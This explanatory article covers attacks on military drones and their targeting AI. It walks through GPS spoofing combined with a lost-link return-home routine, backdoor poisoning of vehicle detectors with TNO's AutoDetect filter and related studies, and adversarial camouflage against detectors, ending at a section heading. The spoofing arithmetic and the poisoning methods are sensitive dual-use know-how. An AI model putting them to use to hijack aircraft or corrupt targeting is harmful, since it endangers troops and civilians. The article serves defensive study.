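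### How "return home" can deliver a drone to the enemy

Many drones respond to a lost link by flying back to where they took off. This is a sensible fail-safe against a broken radio. Against an enemy who can both jam the link and falsify the drone's position, it works as follows:

1. The enemy jams the control link. After a set time without a valid message, the autopilot starts its lost-link routine. The operator can no longer correct the drone's course and may not be able to see it.
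2. The autopilot compares the drone's estimated position with the stored coordinates of its base, and steers to close the gap.
3. The enemy transmits false navigation signals that shift the estimated position by some distance and direction, *d*.
4. The drone flies on until its estimated position matches the base, *h*. Because the estimate equals the true position plus *d*, the drone actually arrives at *h* − *d*.

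If the false signals place the drone 50 kilometres east of its true position as it flies home, it will land 50 kilometres west of its base, and its flight log will record a normal return.

The jamming cuts off the operator, and it also triggers a fail-safe that makes the drone easier to hijack in one respect. The Texas team found that an attacker must estimate where the drone is trying to go, and a drone on its lost-link routine is going to a fixed place that the enemy may already know.

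The routine is vulnerable because it assumes that a drone will rarely lose its control link and satellite navigation on the same flight, whereas an enemy who wants the drone will cause both failures together. The assumption is reasonable for accidents. If the link fails on one flight in 100 and navigation on one in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one flight in 100,000, which a designer can reasonably ignore.

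A hijacked spy drone gives away its technology, but an armed one could do more harm. David Aitel, the head of a security company, warned in the Christian Science Monitor that a captured drone could fire on friendly troops or an embassy. False navigation signals alone would not usually let an enemy fire a drone's weapons. But if a weapon attacks stored coordinates, shifting its estimated position also shifts where it hits.

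### Checking a position before trusting it

The most direct defence is to authenticate the satellite signals. Encryption or a digital signature lets a receiver reject signals that did not come from the real satellites. Authentication does not stop jamming, and it no longer protects a receiver that switches to open signals when jammed, as some experts guessed the RQ-170 had done. Designers can remove that fallback, or let the drone navigate by open signals but not land by them. Authentication may also leave gaps between checks. The civilian schemes under discussion in 2012 would have checked each signal only once every five minutes.

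Another defence is to check the satellite position against inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's acceleration and rotation without an outside signal. Better sensors make this check more effective. Humphreys estimated for the U.S. House of Representatives that a spoofer might impose a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared on a small drone without detection, but only 0.1 on a larger aircraft with better sensors. If the position error starts at zero, a false acceleration *a* increases it to ½*at*² after *t* seconds. After 20 seconds, the error would be 100 metres on the small drone and 20 metres on the larger aircraft. That reduction may be enough protection on a short flight.

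The comparison becomes less reliable over a long flight because inertial sensors drift, and navigation systems commonly use GPS to correct the drift. An attacker who moves the false position slowly enough can therefore corrupt the measurement that should expose the deception.

A camera gives the drone a reference that does not depend on GPS. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) suggested that combining satellite and inertial navigation with a video camera might make spoofing less likely to succeed. The drone compares the ground below with stored images, so an attacker would have to falsify the camera's view of the ground as well as the satellite signals. Cloud, darkness and fresh snow make this comparison harder, and an enemy can also try to deceive the image recognition.

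Drones that fly in groups can check their positions against one another, but a spoofer may shift the whole group in parallel and leave the distances between its members unchanged. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) describes a way to detect this attack from signs that the signals come from a nearby transmitter. Such a transmitter lies in a noticeably different direction from each drone, while a satellite thousands of kilometres away lies in almost the same direction from all of them.

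Once the checks disagree, the drone must respond without relying on the suspect position. Shepard and colleagues recommended pairing detection with a mode for flying without GPS. A drone near its own lines might fly back by compass and inertial sensors until it leaves the area of interference. If a spy drone deep inside Iran landed at once, the enemy would capture it, so its designers might prefer that it erase its data and keep flying towards the border on inertial navigation, even if it crashes on the way.

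If a drone ends its mission whenever its navigation readings disagree, an enemy can stop it with crude false signals. Losing a mission is still much better than losing control of an armed aircraft, but an army that meets interference on most flights can't abandon most of its missions.

### Cables and onboard guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine face interference on that scale. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a visit to one of the antennas that help keep Russian drones from reaching Kyiv. The main threats include the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes, and the Geran, its Russian-made version. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, defence technology adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that two zones of electronic interference over Kyiv block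 the Shaheds that depend on GPS or radio, but that autonomous ones still strike the city.

In October, Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has also equipped Gerans to navigate by comparing the terrain with stored images. These drones depend less on satellite signals, so they are harder for Ukraine to jam or spoof. Much of the information comes from Beskrestnov, who advises one side in the war but has little reason to exaggerate the failures of his own country's defences.

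Other drones keep their human pilot and replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Commands and video travel through the cable, so an enemy has no radio link to jam or imitate. The pilot can steer by the camera, without satellite navigation. Fibre-optic models have risen from about a fifth of the drones in use in Ukraine's National Guard to 70%, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Russian forces stepped up their use of cable-controlled Molniya drones in November, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

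Cables add weight and can snag or break, and a break brings back the lost-link problem. Advertised ranges are increasing. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, found 100 km reels on the Russian market, though their availability does not show that a drone can carry one that far in combat.

Ukraine is also adding last-mile targeting to radio-controlled drones, so they can finish an attack after Russian jamming cuts off the operator. An analyst from Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment described the trend to 24 Канал, in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

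The main reason for all these changes is jamming. The reports describe interference stopping drones from reaching their targets, not the enemy steering large numbers of them elsewhere. But a drone that needs neither radio nor satellites is also much harder to hijack.

### Autonomy as a defence, and the loss of recall

There is a strong case that autonomy protects weapons from takeover. If a weapon accepts no commands after launch and navigates with its own sensors, an enemy has no link to seize and no satellite signal to forge, and the return-home trick fails too. The enemy would have to corrupt the weapon before launch or deceive its camera, and neither would normally let anyone fly it to a chosen airfield.

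Cutting the control link after launch protects a weapon from hijackers, but commanders need the same link to call it back. Suppose that, after launch, a bus stops beside the target, the soldiers there surrender or a ceasefire begins. The pilot of a cable-controlled drone can turn it away, but nobody can redirect a weapon that cannot receive orders. The problem is worse if an enemy has poisoned the weapon's target detector, because the operators may discover the fault from the first wrong strike and have no way to correct or recall other weapons with the same software that are still in the air.

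Limiting the commands a control link accepts avoids part of this dilemma. A weapon could accept an authenticated order to abort but no order to change course or choose a new target. An enemy who forged the abort order could waste the weapon but not redirect it.

Jamming still defeats this design, because authentication verifies that an order is genuine but doesn't ensure that it arrives. The designers still have to choose between a fail-safe weapon and a fail-deadly one. Armies under constant jamming have the most reason to choose the fail-deadly weapon, even though they can't recall it while it is being jammed.

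Losing the ability to recall a drone generally matters more on longer flights. If a small drone loses its link seconds before hitting a tank, there is little time for anyone to change their mind. A Geran may fly for hours towards a city, and a great deal can change on the way. Over short distances, a cable both resists jamming and keeps the pilot in control, so there is no need to choose between the two. Cables cannot yet cover the long flights where recall matters most. The manual control that some US senators want to require by law would also be hardest to guarantee on those flights.

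## Poisoning a military vehicle detector: the TNO experiment of 2025

A weapon that accepts no commands after launch still depends on the model that picks its targets, and an enemy may have corrupted that model months earlier. In September 2025, researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, published one of the few public tests of this attack on a military vehicle detector. *AutoDetect* reports that the attack worked only after the researchers had altered a large share of the training images, and that by then the detector had become much worse at its ordinary job. The researchers also built a filter, also named AutoDetect, that looks for poisoned images before training.

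### The attack and the test data

TNO's scenario is a backdoor attack. An enemy secretly adds a patch to some of the defender's training images and changes their labels, and later attaches the same patch to vehicles or buildings that the defender's cameras are likely to film. The researchers assumed that nobody checks every image in a large public dataset, so even a visible patch could go unnoticed.

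The attack is a modified version of one that Chan, Dong and colleagues developed for civilian object detectors in *BadDet* (2022). *BadDet* describes four forms of attack, in which a trigger makes the detector report a nonexistent object, miss a real one, misclassify one object, or misclassify every object in the image. TNO tested the last form, known as global misclassification, with "military truck" as the attacker's target class. If the attack works, a single patch somewhere in the picture causes the detector to label a parked civilian car as a military truck on the operator's screen.

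Large public datasets of military vehicles are scarce, so the team assembled its own, MilCivVeh, from online sources. It has 1,456 images and 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. By comparison, COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 328,000 images. The team took two widely used detectors already trained on other images, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and trained them further on poisoned versions of MilCivVeh.

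The researchers measured the damage in two ways. The first was the F1 score on clean images, which combines precision (of the vehicles the detector calls tanks, how many are tanks) with recall (of the tanks in the images, how many it labels correctly):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high. The second measure was the attack success rate, here the share of patched test images in which the detector wrongly reported a military truck.

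### What the poisoning achieved

The team repeated the test with nine patch sizes, and the ranges below cover all nine.

| Images poisoned | YOLOv3: F1 on clean images | YOLOv3: attack success | YOLOv10: F1 on clean images | YOLOv10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | – | 94.9% | – |
| 20% | not tested | not tested | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
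| 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

With a fifth of the images poisoned, the attack failed at least nine times in ten. With two fifths poisoned, it succeeded about half the time at best, but the F1 score fell by roughly 20 to 30 points. A developer who expects a score in the nineties and gets 70 will look for the cause. Patch size made no consistent difference, so an attacker would have to find a good combination of settings by trial and error. TNO doubts that an enemy would get the chance to do so unnoticed.

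The researchers name two ways a defender could discover poisoning on this scale. One is to look at the images. If 20% of them have visibly false labels, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8²⁰). If only 1% have false labels, the chance drops to 18%.

The other is to test the detector on correctly labelled images. This works only if the images come from a source that the enemy has not reached. Developers often split one dataset into training and test parts. If the enemy has poisoned that dataset, the test part also contains the patches and false labels, so a detector that had fully learned the backdoor would score perfectly.

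It is also unclear how much of the measured success came from the patch. The poisoned detectors often called vehicles military trucks in clean images as well, in some cases more often than in patched ones. This is what one would expect from a model whose teachers had told it, in up to 40% of its lessons, that whatever it saw was a military truck. The quantity that matters for a backdoor is a difference:

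effect of the patch = share of patched images misread as trucks − share of clean images misread as trucks

If a detector misreads 40% of patched images and 40% of clean ones, the patch has had no effect, even though the attack success rate is 40%. Another run with the same false labels but no patches would have helped to separate the effect of the patches from that of the labels, but TNO did not report one. Its researchers suspect that the labels caused most of the errors. If they are right, the attack makes the detector less accurate but does not give the enemy a backdoor for choosing when the errors occur.

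Attacks succeeded more often in the original BadDet experiments. Chan and colleagues poisoned 30% of the images and attacked YOLOv3 with global misclassification, reaching a success rate of 48.5% on COCO and 75.7% on VOC2007, a public set of about 10,000 photographs. With the same detector and share of poisoned images, TNO reached at most 28.9%. The small size of MilCivVeh may be part of the reason, since a model needs examples to learn a trigger, and 40% of this dataset is fewer than 600 images.

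TNO also picked one of the harder attacks, so its figures are no reason to dismiss BadDet as a whole. The easiest attack in the 2022 experiments made the detector report an object that did not exist, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time with only 10% of the images poisoned. The model only has to learn one more thing to recognise, so the trigger does not have to override what the model has learned about real vehicles. An enemy could use such a trigger to make the detector report a nonexistent missile launcher beside a hospital.

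Later work supports part of TNO's scepticism. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, retested several attacks of this family and concluded that altering the training data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor that hides or relabels objects. They also found that success rates can overstate how well an attack works. When they used BadDet to relabel individual objects in COCO, its success rate was above 99% on three detectors, but those detectors also reported the correct class for between 45% and 76% of the objects. An operator would have seen two labels on one vehicle, a sign that something was wrong.

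Dunnett and colleagues then gave the attacker control of the training process as well as the data. Triggers now made the detectors miss objects in COCO images in about 97% to 98% of cases. On two of the three detectors, the attack lowered the standard accuracy score by only about one point, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor. An army that buys a trained model, or pays an outside company to train one, may therefore run a greater risk than an army that trains its own model on a partly poisoned dataset.

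### How much a low success rate matters

TNO argues that even its lower success rates could cause problems in an operation. The danger depends on what the enemy wants, because a drone's camera records many frames of the same vehicle. Suppose the trigger works in 20% of frames and the frames are independent. Over ten frames, it has an 89% chance of working at least once, but only about a one in ten million chance of working in all ten. A weak backdoor is therefore dangerous if one false detection is enough to put a bus on the list of recommended targets, but it is nearly useless for keeping a tank hidden throughout a drone's pass.

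Consecutive real frames of one vehicle look much alike, so they are not independent, and this brings the two figures closer together. Designers can also require a detection to persist over several frames before the software reports it. That makes it harder to create a false target with a weak trigger, but a trigger that hides vehicles then has more chances to succeed.

The experiment leaves open several questions about real operations. Most of the images in MilCivVeh show vehicles from the ground, at close range and fairly large, whereas drone images show them from above, where they appear smaller. The team added the patches digitally, always in the same corner of the image. On a real truck, the patch's apparent size and angle would change as the drone approached, and mud or shadow may cover it. Dunnett and colleagues compared digital and physical triggers on traffic signs. Triggers added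 digitally made the detector miss signs in 93% to 98% of cases, but triggers placed on real signs and then photographed did so in only 60% to 85%. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for military vehicles.

### How AutoDetect finds a patch

The filter relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. The network learns to rebuild the kinds of pictures it has seen often. A patch that looks like nothing in those pictures comes out badly. AutoDetect uses this as follows:

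1. The defender trains the autoencoder on ordinary photographs. TNO used COCO.
2. The defender runs a small set of clean images from the field of interest through it and measures the reconstruction error at each pixel. For MilCivVeh, 99 images were enough.
3. The software averages the error over every small square of each image, which TNO calls a slice, and fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to all the slice errors.
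4. For each new image, the software finds the slice with the largest error, *q*.
5. It flags the image if Φ((*q* − μ)/σ) > *t*, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value and *t* is a threshold set by the user. TNO recommends 0.95 or higher.

Averaging over slices matters because a patch covers only a small part of a picture. Its error would disappear in an average over the whole image, and if the software checked pixels one by one, a single odd pixel could set off an alarm.

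A user has to measure the false-alarm rate separately on clean images, because a threshold of 0.95 does not mean that 5% of them will raise a false alarm. The software compares the worst slice of an image with a distribution of all slices, and even a clean image's worst slice usually scores well above average.

The team compared AutoDetect with other methods using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

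| Method | MilCivVeh | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD, which locates and removes patches | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM, designed to find factory defects | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |
| TRACE, published scores | – | 0.924 | 0.939 |

Three more methods from factory inspection did no better than chance on COCO, and the team dropped them. These methods work well on a production line, where every picture shows the same part and anything unusual is a defect, but nearly everything in a collection of street scenes is unusual.

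The lead over TRACE means less than the table suggests, because TNO copied TRACE's scores from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead of running the method itself, and because TRACE does a different job. It checks the images that reach a detector already in use. It blends other backgrounds faintly into each image and measures how the detector's confidence changes. Confidence in a real car varies with the surroundings, because a network relies partly on context, but confidence in a false object created by a trigger hardly changes. A second check, which adds foreground detail, looks for triggers that make objects vanish. An army could use both methods, AutoDetect to keep poison out of models it trains itself and TRACE to protect models it bought without seeing the training data.

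AutoDetect rarely detected patches much smaller than its slices, because the average over a slice then consists mostly of ordinary background. In TNO's own attacks, the smallest patches did about as well as the largest, which does not support the researchers' suggestion that such patches may be too small to poison a model effectively. Smaller slices help somewhat, but they make the method more sensitive to noise. One of the three patterns that TNO tried was harder to detect in every dataset. An enemy who knows that the defender uses AutoDetect would look for patterns that the autoencoder rebuilds well, but TNO did not test the method against such an enemy.

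The filter also needs those clean images from the field of interest, and someone has to check that they are clean, though checking 99 images by hand takes only an afternoon. A larger gap in the evidence is that the team never retrained the detector without the flagged images to see whether the attack still worked.

### False alarms when poisoning is rare

In TNO's test of the filter, every image appeared twice, once clean and once with a patch, so half of the images were poisoned. An enemy would be unlikely to poison such a large share. The following example uses invented rates to show why the share matters.

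Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, of which 1% are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of the poisoned ones but also flags 10% of the clean ones. It will flag 95 of the 100 poisoned images and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of flagged images that are poisoned is then:

95 / (95 + 990) ≈ 9%

If half of the images were poisoned, about 90% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. That share is lower when few images are poisoned, even though the filter works equally well, because clean images, which cause the false alarms, then far outnumber poisoned ones.

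Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. If the defender discards them all, 8,915 images remain and only five are poisoned, so the poisoned share falls from 1% to less than 0.06%. This also removes a tenth of the clean images. That is a small loss for COCO, but an army that has struggled to collect 1,500 pictures of tanks may not want to give up 150. The filter might also discard the images most useful for training the detector, because an autoencoder trained on everyday photographs could reconstruct camouflage netting or explosive armour badly.

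TNO also hopes that such a filter will reveal what an opponent is trying to do. 9% is poor for that purpose, because an analyst would have to check about eleven flagged images to find one that the enemy had altered, though that is still much better than checking a hundred.

Some military writers would rather keep poisoned data out of training sets altogether. A 2022 opinion piece from the U.S. Naval Institute advised developers to buy data only from trusted vendors or collect it themselves, and not to share datasets between projects, since one poisoned dataset would corrupt every system trained on it. The advice about sources is sound, but the article acknowledges only the financial costs of not sharing data and overlooks the effect on quality. Where military images are scarce, each project would have a smaller dataset, and a detector trained on fewer images makes more mistakes even if none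 of them are poisoned.

### Poisoning compared with evasion

An enemy could also deceive the finished model without touching the training data. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Marine Corps's staff college, compared the two approaches. In the thesis's scenario, an enemy faces a vehicle detector trained on public images and can either plant altered pictures in that collection or change the look of its own vehicles. The experiment was much simpler and used no pictures.

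Strom generated two clusters of points on a plane and used linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, to draw the straight line that best separated them. Strom then tried to get one chosen point classified with the wrong cluster. The evasion attack moved that point just across the line, while the poisoning attack moved a single training point until the line shifted past the chosen point. Over 10,000 trials, the poisoning attack required a change 164.9 times as large, on average, as the evasion attack did. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy to 77.5% of its previous level.

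The geometry explains both results. One training point among many has little influence on the line, so an attacker has to move that point a very long way. When the line does shift, many other points end up on the wrong side. Similarly, in TNO's detectors, the false labels that were supposed to work only with the patch also caused errors on clean images.

The ratio of 165 should not be applied to real detectors. A neural network can curve its decision boundary around a trigger without changing how it classifies most other images, which a straight-line boundary cannot do, and an attacker who poisons hundreds of images does not have to rely on one extreme example. Results varied even among straight-line methods, since poisoning attacks succeeded only some of the time when Strom also tried a support vector machine. A larger change is also not always harder to make. An attacker can easily alter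 a digital image drastically if nobody looks at it, whereas a tank crew can repaint its vehicle only within limits.

### Removing a backdoor from a trained model

If poisoned images get past every filter, the defender has to find the backdoor in the model. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) showed how this can work in a small neural network in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*. The team, led by Norway's defence research establishment, trained a model to tell malicious network traffic from harmless traffic, a job that military security centres also give to AI. They planted a trigger in 1% of the records and labelled the malicious ones in that 1% as harmless.

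The backdoor was far more effective than anything TNO achieved. The model correctly classified 91% of malicious traffic without the trigger and 5% with it, while its overall accuracy on clean data stayed above 99%. When the trigger was spread over two features of the traffic, the model detected no malicious traffic.

A rate of 1% may have been enough partly because the dataset had about 1.9 million records, so the model was trained on thousands of poisoned examples, compared with a few hundred in MilCivVeh. The trigger was also an exact value in a table, which is easier to learn than a pattern somewhere in a photograph. A low poisoning rate therefore does not guarantee safety, even though TNO's attack failed at a rate twenty times as high.

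To find the backdoor, the team calculated how much each input feature contributed to each of the model's decisions and grouped decisions with similar contributions. The triggered records formed a separate group, in which one or two normally unimportant features had decided the outcome. The team then cut the connections through which those features had produced the false answers. Without retraining, the model again caught 90% to 91% of malicious traffic with the trigger present, and its accuracy on clean traffic was essentially unchanged.

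The conditions favoured the method. The team had planted the backdoor itself, and the network had about 10,500 adjustable weights and 121 inputs, each with a meaning that an analyst can look up. An image detector has millions of weights, and no analyst can say whether a single pixel should matter. The method also works only if the defender has data that contains the trigger, and it cannot distinguish a backdoor from an innocent quirk of the training data, so an expert has to judge each suspicious feature.

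The evidence for larger models is less encouraging. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years on a programme called TrojAI that looked for backdoors in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, write that the programme's most successful approach was to work backwards from a model to the trigger that activates its backdoor. This takes a great deal of computation. It also raises false alarms, because clean models pick up shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, and an enemy may be able to exploit these as it would a planted trigger. The programme found no way to remove a backdoor and be sure that nothing was left.

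Object detectors are especially hard to repair because they make many predictions for each image. When Dunnett and colleagues retrained their backdoored detectors on a small set of clean images, most of the backdoors survived. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) found that existing backdoor detection methods were unreliable against triggers that affect a whole scene, the kind of effect TNO was trying to produce. New repair methods, such as *ODPure* (2026), continue to appear. For a detector trained on a few thousand images, it is probably safer to discard the model and train another on data that people have checked. An army that built on someone else's pretrained model may not have that option because it never had the original data.

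## Disguised targets: attacks on image recognition outside the laboratory

In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber with tyres laid across its wings and the top of its fuselage. The bomber was at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Later pictures showed tyres on other aircraft, including an Su-34 fighter-bomber. If the aim was to deceive software, the ground crews only had to change how the aircraft looked to an approaching camera, and did not need access to the software's training data.

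Some observers thought the tyres might shield the aircraft from drone strikes. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* linked them instead to missiles with image-matching seekers, which compare the view ahead with stored pictures of the target. Ukraine had recently received cruise missiles with infrared seekers of this kind, and tyres could break up an aircraft's outline in an infrared image. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* noted that the Russian channel that posted the Su-34 picture did not explain the tyres. But the channel had called for light rather than hardened shelters over such aircraft, which makes more sense for hiding a plane than for armouring it.

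In 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public event that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated this as confirmation of its theory, but the quote is weaker evidence than that, because in it Moore spoke about computer vision in general and did not name a missile or give a success rate. A seeker that matches stored pictures may also react to clutter differently from a trained detector.

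Russia probably put the tyres on its aircraft to confuse imaging seekers, but it is unknown whether any missile missed because of them. A fair test would compare strikes by the same type of missile on covered and uncovered aircraft, and anyone who has those records has good reason to keep them secret.

Moore was mainly worried about how long retraining takes. If an army needs six months to retrain its model to recognise a plane under tyres, the enemy can switch to another covering the next day.

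### Patterns made for one detector

Unlike tyres, an adversarial patch is a pattern that a computer adjusts repeatedly until a particular detector fails. TNO, the institute behind the poisoning experiment, studied such patches as camouflage for parked aircraft five years earlier. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) digitally pasted patches onto aircraft in 850 overhead test images and ran the YOLOv2 detector on the results. They also tested random patterns of the same size, to separate the effect of the design from that of covering part of the plane.

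The team measured average precision, which combines precision and recall across all the detector's confidence settings. The unpatched images score 100% by definition, because the team counted the detector's own detections in them as correct.

| Patch | Area, as share of the box around the aircraft | Average precision, random pattern | Average precision, adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
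| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch is the strongest evidence that the attack works, since a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. The large random pattern is relevant to the tyres because it shows that unoptimised clutter cut this detector's score almost in half while covering very little of the aircraft.

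The effect depended on the patch being the right size. When the team shrank the large pattern to the small size, its advantage over a random pattern fell from about 47 points to 24. The attacker could also use the exact detector under attack to develop the patch. Adhikari and colleagues had not yet put a printed patch on a real aircraft, but they expected one to work about as well.

### RAND's case that most of these attacks are impractical

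Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, came to doubt that expectation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they imagined American forces searching for a valuable enemy object with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Software screens the data because people can look at only a small part of it, and people then review what it finds. The enemy wants the software to miss the object.

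Zhang and colleagues considered only attacks that change the physical scene or the signal before a sensor records it. They excluded attacks in which the enemy breaks into the American network and alters the images there, because an intruder with that much access could do far more damage in other ways.

**Knowledge of the model.** The team first measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker does not know the target model. Their classifier labelled 73% of a set of small everyday images correctly. An attacker with a perfect copy of the classifier cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and developed the attack on a substitute model, still cut its accuracy to 18%.

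This result fits poorly with one of the report's main findings, that attacks are hard because they demand so much knowledge. RAND answers that an enemy without that knowledge has to do the extra work of collecting and labelling its own images, and that the experiment's uniform images may have made the substitute unusually good. Both points are reasonable. The attack also changed every pixel digitally, which paint cannot do, so the figures are weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of patches.

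*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a physical test in which a drone filmed a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team fixed printed patches up to four feet square to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The same patterns had pushed detection scores close to zero on digital images, but the team could not find a single frame in which the printed patches worked as intended.

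The main RAND report describes what appears to be the same test, but with slightly more success for the attack. It says that at about 100 feet the patches made two detectors identify the Jeep as two objects, and that the effect stopped above that height. The accounts are compatible if "as intended" means hiding the Jeep, since an operator who sees two boxes on one vehicle still knows that something is there.

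The likely reason for the failure is scale:

pixels across the patch = width of the patch / width of ground covered by one pixel

Each pixel in the satellite images that RAND used to train one of its models covers 30 centimetres, so a four-foot patch is only four pixels wide. The digital patches were at least 160 pixels wide. At that resolution, a real patch of that width would measure 48 metres, about the width of an American football field. Distance also coarsens the image, because each pixel covers more ground as the camera moves away. Zhang and colleagues concluded that deceiving a distant surveillance aircraft could take patches at least as large as football fields, which might suit a fixed site but not a truck.

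If a patch hides a vehicle in 99% of frames, software processing 30 frames per second will still detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough to follow it. But as in the poisoning example, real frames are not independent, so a patch may hide a truck for a whole pass from one direction and fail throughout the next.

An enemy may also have simpler options. In the RAND team's tests on software that identifies who is speaking, a sophisticated adversarial attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%. Slightly reducing the recording's sampling rate, which requires no knowledge of the software, lowered it to 32%.

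Simple tricks can fail too. In a simulation of imaging radar, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles reduced a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector brought it back up to 56%. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which draw attention to whatever they are meant to hide.

The argument is strongest for long-range surveillance, and the Jeep test is its weakest part. Only one of the eight patterns had been optimised for changes in size. The patches were designed to create false detections on themselves and suppress real ones nearby, so the Jeep's roof was a poor place for them, as Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge. The detectors were also not well suited to the desert. The experiment is good evidence that a cheap attack with standard tools is likely to fail against detection from the air, but a state with a captured drone and a year to prepare could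 do better.

The larger gap is that RAND studied only hiding targets and left decoys for later work. Decoys matter because a detector that reports a false target can lead to an unintended engagement. Processing many frames favours an attacker who uses decoys, because each frame is another chance to cause a false detection, as with a weak backdoor.

### Tests since 2022

Some later results look much worse for the defender, but many come from tests on toy-sized vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of detectors, using camouflage on a 1:18 scale model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success on a few photographs of printed vehicles 18 centimetres long. The "real-world" tests in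 *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 model cars.

A scale model can reproduce the geometry of a distant vehicle, but not mud, haze, vibration or the way sunlight reflects off a full-size body. These experiments show that a pattern can survive printing and photography, which RAND's patterns mostly did not, but they do not show whether it would work on a battlefield.

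Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured more carefully how conditions affect an attack. They placed a two-metre decal on simulated vehicles and counted how often a model that outlines vehicles in aerial images missed a vehicle it had previously detected.

| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Height 19–30 m, camera nearly overhead | 69.1% |
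| Height 30–40 m, camera nearly overhead | 18.2% |
| Height 50–63 m, camera nearly overhead | 3.6% |
| Camera within 10° of straight down, all heights | 28.9% |
| Camera 30–40° from straight down, all heights | 7.4% |
| Camera 60–70° from straight down, all heights | 0% |
| Morning, midday and evening light | 17.4%, 11.8% and 10.8% |

Distance and angle mattered far more than light. Doubling the height from about 25 to 50 metres removed nearly all of the effect, much as RAND's argument predicts. Success also varied by target model, ranging from 1% to 88% at a single viewing angle across the models the team tried, most of which the attacker had never seen. An enemy who does not know which model a drone carries cannot predict where in that range the attack's success rate will fall.

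Another of the team's tests helps explain why laboratory success rates are so high. When the team designed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, every attack succeeded. A single printable decal that had to work on all vehicles from all positions succeeded in 42% of the same images. An army cannot repaint a truck for each image a passing drone takes, so only the second figure is relevant to camouflage.

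Shrestha and colleagues also found that between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success against ordinary detectors came from having an object of that size on the vehicle, regardless of its pattern. Researchers who don't test a plain sheet of the same size may therefore overstate the pattern's effect.

They then photographed printed decals on two die-cast models. None of the 21 attacks at simulated heights of about 20 to 50 metres succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, since at that rate all 21 attacks would still fail about 5% of the time (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05). They warn against applying this limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

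Shrestha and colleagues cite an experiment in which Du and colleagues installed patches on and near real cars and reported that the patches worked against an overhead detector. RAND's negative result therefore does not hold in every case, although two other physical studies agree with it.

All this suggests that RAND was right about high-flying surveillance but may have been too reassuring about attack drones. A small drone with last-mile targeting ends its flight within a few metres of the vehicle, where a patch fills many pixels. But the drone has usually seen the vehicle from further away already. If its software locks on at 200 metres and then follows the moving shape, a pattern that works only at 25 metres takes effect too late. The patch is more likely to work against a drone that searches for targets at low altitude or rechecks its target before striking.

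### Heat, radar and combined sensors

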